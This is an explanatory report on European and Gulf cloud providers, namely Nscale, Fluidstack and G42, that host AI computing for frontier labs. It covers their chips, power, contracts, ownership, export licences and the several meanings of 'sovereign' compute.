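# European and Gulf cloud providers that host computing for frontier AI labs

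## What is a sovereign neocloud?

A neocloud is a cloud company that rents out the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and sells little else. The largest general-purpose cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers and sell thousands of services, from databases to office software. Some neoclouds, and some of the governments that welcome them, call the neoclouds' data centres "sovereign", meaning that the computing is in some sense under a nation's control.

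Frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) or their hyperscaler partners use or plan to use capacity from three such companies from Europe and the Gulf. They are Nscale, a British company; Fluidstack, which started in Britain; and G42, a state-backed group in Abu Dhabi, with its cloud arm Core42. All three depend on American chips, and most of their largest customers are American.

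### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, a job that splits into many small calculations done at the same time. The arithmetic of an AI model splits in much the same way. The American company Nvidia is the dominant designer. No single chip can train a frontier model, so Nvidia also sells chips already wired together. Its GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet, or rack, that holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors working as one unit, according to Nvidia's specification. A cluster is a set of these racks joined by a fast network, so that one job can spread over thousands of chips. The data centre is the building that houses the cluster, with its power supply and cooling.

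People in the industry measure data centres in megawatts because electricity tends to limit how much computing they can hold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres in the United States will together need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of the country's average generating capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A megawatt figure may cover only the computing equipment or the whole facility, which at peak draws about 1.4 times as much, by Epoch AI's estimate, because of cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Two sites that both advertise 100 megawatts may therefore differ by 40% in the computing they hold.

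A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). This gives a rough conversion of 350 chips per megawatt. Each chip, with its share of the networking and cooling, needs about 2.9 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle would draw if it ran day and night.

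The figure holds up tolerably well from the other direction. Nvidia gives 125 kilowatts as the normal power allowance for a rack of GB200s, the model before the GB300. Divided among 72 chips that is 1.7 kilowatts each, and multiplying by Epoch AI's 1.4 gives 2.4. The remaining half-kilowatt or so presumably goes to equipment outside the rack, to the newer chip's greater appetite and to whatever reserve the operator keeps. Nvidia has also published a sample budget for a 100-megawatt site:

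| Use of the power | Megawatts |
| --- | --- |
| Facility overhead, such as cooling | 20 |
| Losses in the racks | 10 |
| Lost while jobs fail, restart or save their progress | 10 |
| Left for AI work | 60 |

On that budget, only about 1.7 of the 2.9 kilowatts does anything a customer would pay for.

Announcements vary widely around the average. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* gives chip counts and megawatts for three planned Nscale sites, which work out at 1.6 kilowatts a chip in Portugal, 2.3 in Texas and 3.3 in Iceland. The Portuguese figure is lower than the rack allowance alone, so something is probably missing from it. The ratio will also change over time. Nvidia reports that operators can fit 39% more GB200 racks into the same power supply by using software that redistributes unused power. I would be wary of any chip count based only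 on a megawatt figure, but 2.9 kilowatts a chip is accurate enough to identify an announcement that is off by a factor of three.

### What a neocloud sells, and why anyone rents it

The simplest product is "bare metal", meaning physical servers on which the tenant installs its own software. The next step up is a managed cluster, where the provider also runs the software that assigns jobs to the machines. Nscale offers both, along with virtual machines (slices of a server that behave like separate computers) and an inference service, which lets customers send requests to a model that is already running. At each step up, the provider takes over more of the work of running the system.

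At the largest scale, a neocloud supplies a whole site. It finds the land and power, builds to the tenant's specification and leases the capacity to the tenant for years at a time. Microsoft ordered 1.35 gigawatts of such capacity from Nscale in March 2026, SiliconANGLE reports, and is the anchor tenant (the main customer, whose contract justifies building) of a campus in West Virginia. At 350 chips per megawatt, 1.35 gigawatts would power about 470,000 chips, though the campus will use a later generation that draws more power per chip.

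Many neoclouds began in cryptocurrency mining, according to Built In's *AI's Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush*. Miners had GPUs and knew how to house many power-hungry machines in one building, so when the crypto market cooled they could offer both to AI companies. Nscale's founder, Josh Payne, had earlier co-founded Arkon Energy, which supplied infrastructure to miners. Neoclouds got their opening in the AI boom of 2023, when even the hyperscalers ran short of computing capacity. Renting four servers with Nvidia's H100 chips for a month could then cost nearly $300,000, according to the investment firm Activant Capital.

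Shortage explains how neoclouds got started, but even a company as rich as Microsoft continues to rent from one, partly to get capacity sooner and partly for financial reasons. According to Computer Weekly, a conventional data centre takes 24 to 36 months to build, while prefabricated modules can arrive in months. A provider that already has land and a grid connection can supply capacity sooner than a company starting from scratch. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, most of it for computing hardware. A tenant can spread that cost over years of payments and, if demand falls, leave when the contract ends, while the provider keeps the building and the ageing chips.

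The provider has to raise the money first. Nscale had $5.5 billion of debt when it filed to go public (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*), and it warned investors that it would need more capital. A long contract with a financially strong tenant makes borrowing easier, which is one reason neoclouds publicize their contracts so heavily.

Those contracts can give a misleading idea of size. Nscale had about $51 billion of contracted revenue in 2026 but took in a little over $100 million in a recent quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. A multi-year deal counts in full toward contracted revenue on the day of signing, perhaps years before any chips are running. Announced capacity, contracted capacity and chips licensed for export may not exist yet, whereas active capacity is already serving customers.

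### The layers of a project

A headline about "a British data centre" or "an Emirati AI campus" folds together several things that different companies can hold:

- Land and power: the site, the grid connection and the electricity supply.
- The building, including its cooling and backup systems.
- The chips, which one company designs and another buys.
- Operation: the staff and software that keep the machines running and assign them to customers.
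- The tenant, which rents the capacity and decides what runs on it.
- The end user, who sends a question or a task to the tenant's model.

A single data centre can involve several countries. In Sines, on the Portuguese coast, Nscale has agreed to install more than 66,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. The site is in Portugal, the provider is British, and the chip designer and the tenant are American. If a hospital in Germany uses a Microsoft service that runs there, a fourth country is involved.

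Investment also crosses borders. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reports that the Norwegian industrial group Aker put $285 million in cash and land into Nscale for a 9.3% stake. A data centre was planned on that land, with OpenAI as its anchor customer. OpenAI has since stepped back from the project and the tenant has changed, but the site is still in Norway and the provider is still British. Just Security notes that the Abu Dhabi investor MGX has put money into a data centre in Paris whose anchor customer is Mistral, the French AI company.

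### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Nscale's US lobbying registration, filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, lists its business as "Neocloud company", while the firm advertises a "sovereign" AI platform to customers. The "sovereign" label has commercial value. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey of what companies sell under that name, says sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. The survey finds the concept badly underspecified, with governments using it for anything from national language models to domestic chip factories. When applied to a data centre, it usually has one of four meanings.

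The simplest definition of "sovereign" is that the machines are inside the country. This is easy to check, but not every government thinks it is enough. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) uses "domestic compute" for privately owned capacity on British soil. It reserves "sovereign" for computing that the public sector owns or allocates, which the government expects to be the smallest part of the national supply. By that definition, a privately owned Nscale site in England is domestic rather than sovereign, unless the state can allocate some of its chips. Yet Nscale has called itself Britain's "only full-stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider", and a government press release about creating sovereign capacity with OpenAI named it as a British firm.

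A second meaning of sovereignty is ownership, judged by the nationality of the company that owns or operates the site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI purpose. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024, before much of the recent building, and no operator could be identified for projects worth 36% of the total value. Still, the gap between 18% and 48% suggests that American firms run the big sites, which are the ones that matter for frontier AI.

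The third meaning is governing law, or whose courts and ministries can give binding orders about the site. This depends on both location and ownership. As Richardson and colleagues explain, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. Two states can therefore claim authority over the same building. For this reason, the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) assesses how well a service is insulated from legal claims made elsewhere, as well as whether European law applies to it.

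Of the meanings of "sovereign", power over use is the closest to what people usually imagine. It is the power to decide what the chips work on, who gets them first in a shortage and whom the operator may refuse. Much of this power is exercised through software. The control plane is the program that assigns machines and enforces the rules, and according to the research firm S&P Global, whoever controls it controls the infrastructure. Britain's phrase "allocated by the public sector" also fits this meaning, since a government can have a right to use chips it does not own.

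A data centre can meet one of the four criteria for sovereignty and fail the other three, as a hypothetical case shows. An American neocloud owns a data centre outside Aarhus, in Denmark, and manages the chips from an office in Texas. An American lab has rented all of it for ten years. The site passes on location because the computing is in Denmark, but it fails on ownership. Danish planning, labour and data-protection law bind the site, but American courts can also give orders to the company that runs it, so Danish law is not the only law that applies. No Danish university has a right to use the machines. The state might be able to have the electricity cut off, but that would only stop the lab's work, not make the chips available for Danish use. If a Danish pension fund then bought the building, one more layer would be Danish, but the lab's jobs would run exactly as before.

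Sovereignty is better treated as a matter of degree, and the European Commission has begun to buy cloud services on that basis. In April 2026 it awarded a €180 million contract to four providers after scoring bidders on 48 criteria in eight categories, including law, operations and supply chain (European Commission, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained*, 2026). It also uses separate assurance levels, the highest of which is "full sovereignty". Few countries could reach that level for frontier AI. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argue that full sovereignty is out of reach for most nations, and that those relying on foreign companies may have their access restricted, revoked or made subject to conditions.

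### Export licences

For the chips themselves, the US government largely sets such conditions. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad, often with conditions on who may use it and how. US law applies to the product as well as the seller, and it covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A later resale or transfer between two other countries can therefore need US approval too.

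In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to each of G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, enough for about one 100-megawatt site each. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Waiting for permission can delay a national project. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Kazakhstan's first supercomputer ran late because of American controls on Nvidia chips. In July 2026 the department lifted its restrictions on chip exports to the UAE, but not to Saudi Arabia. The conditions on G42's earlier shipments no longer apply to new ones.

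## What do Nscale and Fluidstack host, for whom and where?

In mid-November 2026, Nscale had about 50,000 AI chips running and contracts for 461,000. Microsoft and Anthropic account for most of the contract value. Fluidstack's largest known programme is also for Anthropic, on sites in Texas and New York. Both providers announced large European projects in 2025, but several have since lost a tenant or stalled, and the biggest new commitments are in the United States.

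### Who owns Nscale

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, Josh Payne's earlier company, which began as a cryptocurrency miner in Melbourne. Nscale has used its current name since May 2024. In May 2026, a newly formed English company, Nscale Limited, became the ultimate parent of both the Nscale group and Arkon, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026).

On 18 September 2026 Nscale applied to sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange by filing an S-1, the prospectus that US law requires. It filed an amended version on 12 November. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so it is better evidence than a press release, even though much of what Nscale's S-1 covers is still a plan.

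Aker, the Norwegian industrial group, is a leading shareholder in Nscale. Its subsidiary Aker DC Holdings owns 22.68%, according to a July 2026 lobbying registration held by the Clerk of the US House of Representatives. Aker bought 9.3% in 2025. The stake probably grew because of a joint venture that the two companies set up to build in Norway. Particle News reports that Nscale has since absorbed the venture, and Aker presumably received Nscale shares in exchange. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, sits on Nscale's board.

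Nvidia's position is more unusual, because it is Nscale's shareholder, supplier, lender and guarantor. It owns more than 5% of Nscale and is its only GPU supplier, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. It has also agreed to guarantee up to $860 million of Nscale's obligations under a lease in Ward County, Texas. In September 2026 Nscale arranged more than $3 billion of convertible debt, which lenders can turn into shares. Nvidia's part is $2 billion, according to Dina.

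After Nscale's share sale, Nvidia alone will hold a special class of non-voting shares. Any part of its stake held in these shares will entitle it to a share of the profits but no vote in electing directors. Nvidia's influence comes from its chips, which Nscale needs to fill its data centres. Nscale warned investors that Nvidia has no duty to give it priority, good prices or early access to new products.

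### What Nscale has sold and what it has built

Nscale reports its contracted revenue as "total contract value" and calls the part that comes from capacity already in service "active". The two filings, as EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) and Dina summarise them, give these figures:

| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Active share |
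| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2025 | $0.5bn | $38.0bn | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6bn | $103.4bn | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4bn | $105.8bn | 6.0% |

The number of running chips doubled over the same autumn, from 25,000 to about 50,000, and the number of active sites rose from five to seven, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). About 11% of the contracted chips are now running, but they account for only 6% of the contracted money. That is about $128,000 of contract value per running chip, compared with about $230,000 per chip across the whole order book, probably because Nscale's later contracts run longer or involve newer, more expensive chips.

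Nscale's two largest customers, Microsoft and Anthropic, account for $88.4 billion, or 85%, of the September total. Microsoft has signed several agreements since late 2025, worth about $43.8 billion and running to 2033. Anthropic's agreements, signed in August 2026, are worth up to $44.6 billion, an amount Nscale reaches only if it delivers everything. Among the smaller customers is Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, which committed to renting up to 100,000 GPUs. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, reports that Nscale took a stake in Figure as part of that deal. Nscale had also reportedly talked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, about supplying computing.

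Nscale's current revenue is just as concentrated. One customer supplied 52% of it in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). The largest customer in 2025, which 金融界 identifies as Microsoft, supplied 73%. Anthropic's capacity does not exist yet, so for now Nscale is largely a supplier to Microsoft.

Most of these contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. This protects Nscale if demand for AI drops after a site opens, but not while the site is unfinished, because payment depends on delivery. Nscale estimates that it lost $1.69 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $307.5 million. Deutscher counted 11 further projects under way in September.

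When Microsoft contracts for the chips, outsiders also may not know whose models will run on them. Microsoft can use the chips for its own products or rent them to others, including OpenAI, a large customer of its cloud.

### Narvik

In July 2025 Nscale, Aker and OpenAI announced "Stargate Norway", a data centre project in Narvik. Narvik is a Norwegian port inside the Arctic Circle, with cheap hydroelectric power and a cold climate. The project is named after Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres in the United States. Nscale gave a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Computer Weekly reports that the plans called for 230 megawatts at first and another 290 later.

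Two months after the OpenAI announcement, the Nscale–Aker joint venture signed a separate agreement with Microsoft for capacity in Narvik. GMT8 Press' *Nscale Rises Rapidly to Prominence in AI Infrastructure* describes it as a five-year deal worth $6.2 billion. By the autumn of 2025, the campus had two prospective American tenants: Microsoft, which had a priced contract, and OpenAI, which had let the project use its brand.

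In April 2026 OpenAI dropped out, and Microsoft took over the capacity. OpenAI reportedly still expected to use computing in Norway, but to rent it through Microsoft instead of directly from Nscale. If that happens, OpenAI's models may still run in the halls announced for them. But OpenAI would be Microsoft's customer, with no contract with the company that runs the building, and Microsoft would decide how much of the site OpenAI got.

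The Norwegian firm Aker supplied the land for the project. Nordkraft, a Norwegian regional energy group, has formed a joint venture with Nscale called Nordscale Operations to manage the data centre's facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Nscale arranged $790 million of committed loans. Lenders may provide another $790 million for a further 115 megawatts but have not committed to it, according to Blackridge Research's *Nscale Raises $790 Million in Financing for Norway AI Data Center Expansion*.

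In September 2026 Norway's energy regulator, NVE, warned Nscale that it might impose a recurring fine. NVE said Nscale had begun building in Narvik without first submitting a required analysis of how the site's waste heat could be used, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). This regulatory power applies to Nscale whoever the tenant is, but it is modest compared with deciding what the chips are used for.

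Nscale looks unlikely to meet its original target of 100,000 chips at Narvik by the end of the year. It had about 50,000 chips running across all its sites in mid-November, so Narvik alone would have to add more than 50,000 in six weeks. Nscale attributes part of its revenue growth to chips that began operating in Portugal and Norway in the first half of 2026, but it has several Norwegian sites, so the Norwegian part of that growth may not have come from Narvik.

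One of the others is at Glomfjord, south of Narvik. SiliconANGLE (2025) described an Nscale facility in Norway that ran on 30 megawatts of hydroelectric power, but a year later only 6.4 of Glomfjord's planned 30 megawatts were running and the site was six months late, according to Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*. Leaks in the cooling system, regulatory hurdles and a fire had slowed the work. At roughly 350 chips per megawatt, 6.4 megawatts is enough for a little over 2,000 chips.

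### Loughton and Stargate UK

In January 2025, when the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, Nscale announced a $2.5 billion investment in British data centres and a contract for a site at Loughton, Essex, on the edge of London, with a data centre due there by 2026. Nscale expanded these plans on 16 September 2025, alongside a technology partnership between the British and American governments, and promised up to 58,640 Nvidia GPUs in the UK (Nscale, 2025). The expanded package had two main parts.

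The larger firm order was for Loughton, where Nscale was to install 23,040 GPUs for Microsoft in what the companies called the UK's largest AI supercomputer. The site would start at 50 megawatts and could grow to 90. The initial 50 megawatts works out to about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, which is believable if it covers only the computing equipment. The GPUs were due in the first quarter of 2027, although Nscale at one point aimed to have the site running by the end of 2026.

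On 18 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. Grid officials had told Nscale not to expect adequate power at Loughton until the 2030s. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, treats the power shortage as what derailed the project. Dina notes that the Telegraph did not give Microsoft's reason, and Microsoft did not comment, though the shortage is the obvious explanation. Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue". It said its other Microsoft contracts were unaffected, and that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power.

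The grid problem had been public since July. A site that cannot get electricity for several years is of little use to a tenant that needs computing soon. The Loughton tenant was also free to leave before any chips had arrived, while Nscale kept the land and still faced the grid problem.

Despite losing Microsoft's order of 23,040 chips for Loughton, Nscale reported a higher total contract value in November than in August, and about 461,000 active and contracted GPUs in both filings. Other orders may have replaced the Loughton chips, or the GPU count may predate Microsoft's exit.

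The second part of the September 2025 package was Stargate UK, a partnership between Nscale, OpenAI and Nvidia. It was meant to run OpenAI's models in Britain, particularly for "sovereign workloads", meaning jobs for which the location of the computing matters, such as some public services. OpenAI would begin with 8,000 GPUs and could expand to about 31,000, according to notes kept by Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer. Only the initial 8,000 was close to a commitment, and it was about a third of Microsoft's order at Loughton.

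OpenAI stepped back from both Stargate UK and Narvik in April 2026. It described the British project as paused and said energy costs and regulation would have to improve first. 金融界 reports that Google plans to take OpenAI's place. Whether or not it does, both original tenants left within 13 months of the September 2025 announcement, and Nscale lost the two projects that had earned it a place in the government's announcements about sovereign computing.

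### Monarch

Anthropic's capacity is to be at the Monarch Compute Campus, a site of up to 2,250 acres in Mason County, West Virginia, that Nscale bought in March 2026. The site's main attraction is its power supply, which does not depend on waiting for a grid connection, the problem that stopped Loughton. West Virginia has certified the site as a microgrid, a local electricity system that can run by itself, and Nscale will generate all the electricity there. The Information reports a plan for roughly 1,000 gas-fired generators from Caterpillar. Nscale expects 2 gigawatts of power by the first half of 2028, according to its announcement, carried by AAP, and hopes eventually to exceed 8 gigawatts.

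Microsoft was the campus's first prospective tenant, signing a letter of intent with Nscale for 1.35 gigawatts in March 2026 (Nscale, 2026). Such letters usually leave both sides free to withdraw, and Microsoft withdrew during the summer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. (An October article on the same website still mentioned the letter without saying that it had lapsed.) Anthropic replaced Microsoft as the anchor tenant in August.

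Anthropic has contracted for about 460 megawatts, roughly a third of the 1.35 gigawatts planned for the campus's first three buildings. Nscale will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, and the first should come online in late 2027. The contract runs for six years, and at its full value Anthropic would pay about $7.4 billion a year, or $16 million per megawatt.

On 29 September, Anthropic also used a contractual right to open talks about the second building, ServerNews reports. The two companies had 60 days, until 28 November, to negotiate in good faith. If they sign, Anthropic has 15 working days to ask for the third building, which would start another 60 days of talks. These terms give Anthropic priority for the space without obliging it to take any.

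Under one of Nscale's agreements with Anthropic, the rental period for each batch of capacity begins only when Anthropic accepts that batch. If Nscale misses its deadlines, even because a supplier was late, Anthropic may be able to end the contract without penalty. Nscale had no binding commitment for the money it needs to build. It said in its filing that it was confident it could raise the money in time, based on talks with lenders and its record at other sites.

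Dina reports that the Anthropic campus needs at least $30 billion more, about 100 times Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. If that figure covers only the 460 megawatts already sold, it comes to about $65 billion per gigawatt, more than twice the typical cost according to Epoch AI. The Information puts Nvidia-powered servers alone at more than $50 billion per gigawatt, so a newer generation of chips and a private power station could explain much of the gap. On the same assumption, Nscale would have less than $15 billion of Anthropic's $44.6 billion left for fuel, staff, interest and profit over six years, though it would still own the site and the used chips at the end.

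Anthropic has secured a large block of future computing at little immediate risk, and Nscale bears most of the risk of delay. Anthropic still depends on Nscale delivering on time, because if it cancelled, it would still need chips in 2027.

### Portugal, Texas and the smaller sites

In October 2025 Nscale and Microsoft signed the contract behind much of Nscale's present work. It covered about 200,000 GB300 chips in Norway, the UK, Portugal and the United States. Nscale (2025) called it one of the largest AI infrastructure contracts ever, and the press reported a value of up to $24 billion. The largest site, in Texas, was to have about 104,000 chips, roughly half the total, although Nscale is a European company that works mostly in Europe.

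The Texas project is probably the 200-megawatt data centre that Nscale is building in Ward County, west Texas. Nvidia guarantees part of the lease. Nscale is spending $1.85 billion on the data centre and plans to fit some of the racks with Rubin chips. Wheatley reported in October that the Texan, Portuguese and Norwegian parts of the Microsoft contract were still believed to be on track.

Sines, in Portugal, has gone better than Loughton. The original contract was for about 12,600 chips, and Nscale's Portuguese deployment began operating in the first half of 2026. Nscale has since agreed to add the 66,000 Rubin chips already mentioned, with the new infrastructure costing €695 million. That is about €10,500 per chip, much too little to buy the chips themselves, so it probably covers the building and its electrical equipment. The Next Web reports that the site has permits for 1.2 gigawatts,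 so permits are unlikely to limit it soon.

Nscale also rents space in data centres run by other companies (colocation). In September, four of its five active facilities were colocation sites. Colocation gives Nscale capacity quickly, but it has to rely on another company to run the building. Nscale lists colocation sites in Oslo and Stavanger, and more than 4,600 chips planned for Keflavik, Iceland. It also expected 40 megawatts of capacity in Madison, North Carolina, during 2026.

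Deutscher places the five active facilities in Ireland (almost certainly a mistake for Iceland), Norway and Portugal, so every Nscale chip in service at the end of August was in Europe. Nscale has since opened two more sites and, in November, switched on its first Vera Rubin servers at a location it did not name, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*.

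### Fluidstack

Fluidstack began in 2017 as an Oxford start-up that rented out spare GPUs in other people's data centres. It still owns less of what it operates than Nscale does. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres with Fluidstack, beginning in Texas and New York. The sites would come online during 2026. The $50 billion is Anthropic's figure for the whole programme, not Fluidstack's revenue or the price of a known number of megawatts.

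The buildings Fluidstack uses belong to other companies, several of them current or former bitcoin miners. TeraWulf leases it space at Lake Mariner, the site of a former coal power station in western New York (about 360 megawatts). Cipher Mining leases it a site called Barber Lake in Colorado City, Texas (about 168 megawatts). A third project, in Abernathy, Texas, is a joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack (about 168 megawatts). These figures are for the power available for computing and come from the landlords' 2025 announcements.

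Those announcements named Fluidstack as the tenant and did not mention Anthropic. The match with Anthropic's programme is inferred from the states, the dates and Google's role in the leases. The inference is fairly strong, but some of the capacity could be for someone else.

Google agreed to cover Fluidstack's lease obligations, up to a limit, if Fluidstack could not pay. A landlord needs to borrow billions to convert a bitcoin mine into an AI data centre, and banks would hesitate to lend against the promises of a company as young as Fluidstack. The initial limits were $3.2 billion at Lake Mariner, $1.4 billion at Barber Lake and $1.3 billion at Abernathy. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf and Cipher. Nvidia plays roughly the same role for Nscale's landlord in Ward County.

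Google also has a direct interest in filling the buildings. It designs AI chips called tensor processing units (TPUs), and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Two months later Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce TPUs, disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of racks. This suggests that Anthropic buys at least some of the chips itself. Fluidstack would then own neither the machines it installs and runs nor the buildings that house them, and it would rely on credit that Google supports.

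Fluidstack controls only operations at such a site. Operations matter a great deal for access to the machines, but Fluidstack would be easier to replace there than Nscale would be at Monarch, where Nscale also controls the land and power.

The landlords planned to open the first halls during 2026 and deliver most of the capacity by the end of the year. Given what happened at Glomfjord and Loughton, the arrival of those dates is not enough evidence to count the 700 megawatts as active.

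Fluidstack's main European project was a planned one-gigawatt campus in France, which would run on the country's largely nuclear electricity. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the French government in February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. The first phase was to cost €10 billion and open in 2026. Fluidstack reportedly withdrew in early 2026 to concentrate on the United States, and it has reportedly moved its headquarters from London to New York. If so, it is European mainly by origin. Its most important tenant, guarantor and landlords are American, and the sites are in the United States.

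### How much of this capacity is in Europe?

For Anthropic, none of the capacity described here is in Europe. Monarch and the Fluidstack programme are both entirely American.

About 57% of Microsoft's chips are for sites in Europe, and the share is somewhat higher with the extra capacity at Narvik included. The October 2025 contract was for about 200,000 chips. Adding the 66,000 for Sines and subtracting those for Loughton gives about 243,000, of which 104,000 are for Texas and the rest for Europe.

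Measured in megawatts, about 35% of the capacity that Nscale has sold to Microsoft and Anthropic would be in Europe, or 40% if Nscale also builds the extra 115 megawatts in Narvik. At 2.9 kilowatts a chip, Microsoft's chips would need about 400 megawatts in Europe and 300 in Texas. Anthropic's 460 megawatts at Monarch bring the American total to 760. Including Fluidstack's three sites lowers Europe's share to between a fifth and a quarter. These estimates mix different ways of counting power and assume that every project goes ahead, so they could easily be off by several percentage points.

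All of Nscale's running capacity, by contrast, was in Europe at the end of August. It amounted to 55 megawatts, about 4% of the 1.37 gigawatts that Nscale then counted as active or contracted. If the contracts are fulfilled, the American share of running capacity will grow quickly from late 2027, when the first building at Monarch is due to open.

| Site | Host country | Provider | Tenant | Chips or megawatts | Status |
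| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narvik | Norway | Nscale | Microsoft; first announced for OpenAI | 230 MW planned, with 290 MW to follow | Contracted and under construction |
| Glomfjord | Norway | Nscale | Not named | 6.4 of 30 MW running | Partly active, six months late |
| Loughton | UK | Nscale | None; Microsoft reportedly left in October 2026 | 23,040 chips, 50 MW | Stalled, with no adequate grid power until the 2030s |
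| Stargate UK | UK | Nscale | None confirmed; OpenAI stepped back in April 2026 | 8,000 chips, with an option on about 31,000 | Paused |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 12,600 chips, then over 66,000 more | First deployment apparently active; expansion contracted |
| Ward County, Texas | US | Nscale | Probably Microsoft | 200 MW; about 104,000 chips in the original contract | Contracted and under construction |
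| Monarch, West Virginia | US | Nscale | Anthropic | About 460 MW | Contracted; first chips due in late 2027 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | US | Fluidstack | Probably Anthropic | About 360 MW | Leased; delivery due during 2026 |
| Barber Lake, Texas | US | Fluidstack | Probably Anthropic | 168 MW | Leased; delivery due during 2026 |
| Abernathy, Texas | US | Fluidstack | Probably Anthropic | 168 MW | Leased; delivery due during 2026 |
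| French campus | France | Fluidstack | None named | 1,000 MW | Announced in 2025; Fluidstack reportedly withdrew |

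## How did G42 come to host computing for American companies in Abu Dhabi?

G42 began dropping its Chinese suppliers in 2023, and Microsoft became a shareholder the next year. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would mostly use. OpenAI is to be the first large tenant. By 8 December 2026 G42 had finished two buildings there and was starting to test them, but there was no public sign that the campus was serving a customer.

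### Who owns and runs G42

G42 started in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He also chairs the council that steers Abu Dhabi's AI policy. Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, owns part of G42, as do Microsoft and the American private-equity firm Silver Lake. The size of most of these stakes is not public.

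Peng Xiao, the chief executive, runs G42 day to day. Its most important subsidiaries for hosting are Khazna Data Centers, which develops and runs the buildings, and Core42, which installs the machines and assigns them to cloud customers. Nscale does both jobs within one company.

Khazna operates 30 data centres in the UAE, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*. Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX became minority shareholders in Khazna in April 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, which has invested in Khazna's tenant, OpenAI. He therefore has a role in both Khazna and a company that has invested in Khazna and OpenAI, and he also advises the UAE government on security.

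### The break with Chinese suppliers

G42 once worked closely with Chinese companies. During the pandemic it ran Covid tests with the genetics company BGI and vaccine trials with the state-owned drug maker Sinopharm. It used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology group under American sanctions, and its investment fund held shares in ByteDance. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that American intelligence agencies feared genetic data and American technology could reach China through G42. In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' select committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company denied the allegations.

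By then G42 had a strong commercial reason to choose the United States over China. In October 2023 the United States had extended its export license requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE, so G42 needed US government approval for every large purchase from Nvidia. Xiao told the Financial Times that December that G42 could not work with both countries and was phasing out Chinese hardware. In February 2024 the company said that it had sold its Chinese investments. The fund that had held them reportedly passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, so he may have cut fewer ties with China than G42 did.

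Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, taking a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. The Biden administration had encouraged the deal. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies made security commitments to the American and Emirati governments. The board seat gave Microsoft more insight into G42's plans than control over them, because a single director can question management and vote but cannot overrule the majority. The deal also tied Microsoft's money and reputation to G42's conduct, and Microsoft was a company that American officials could hold to account.

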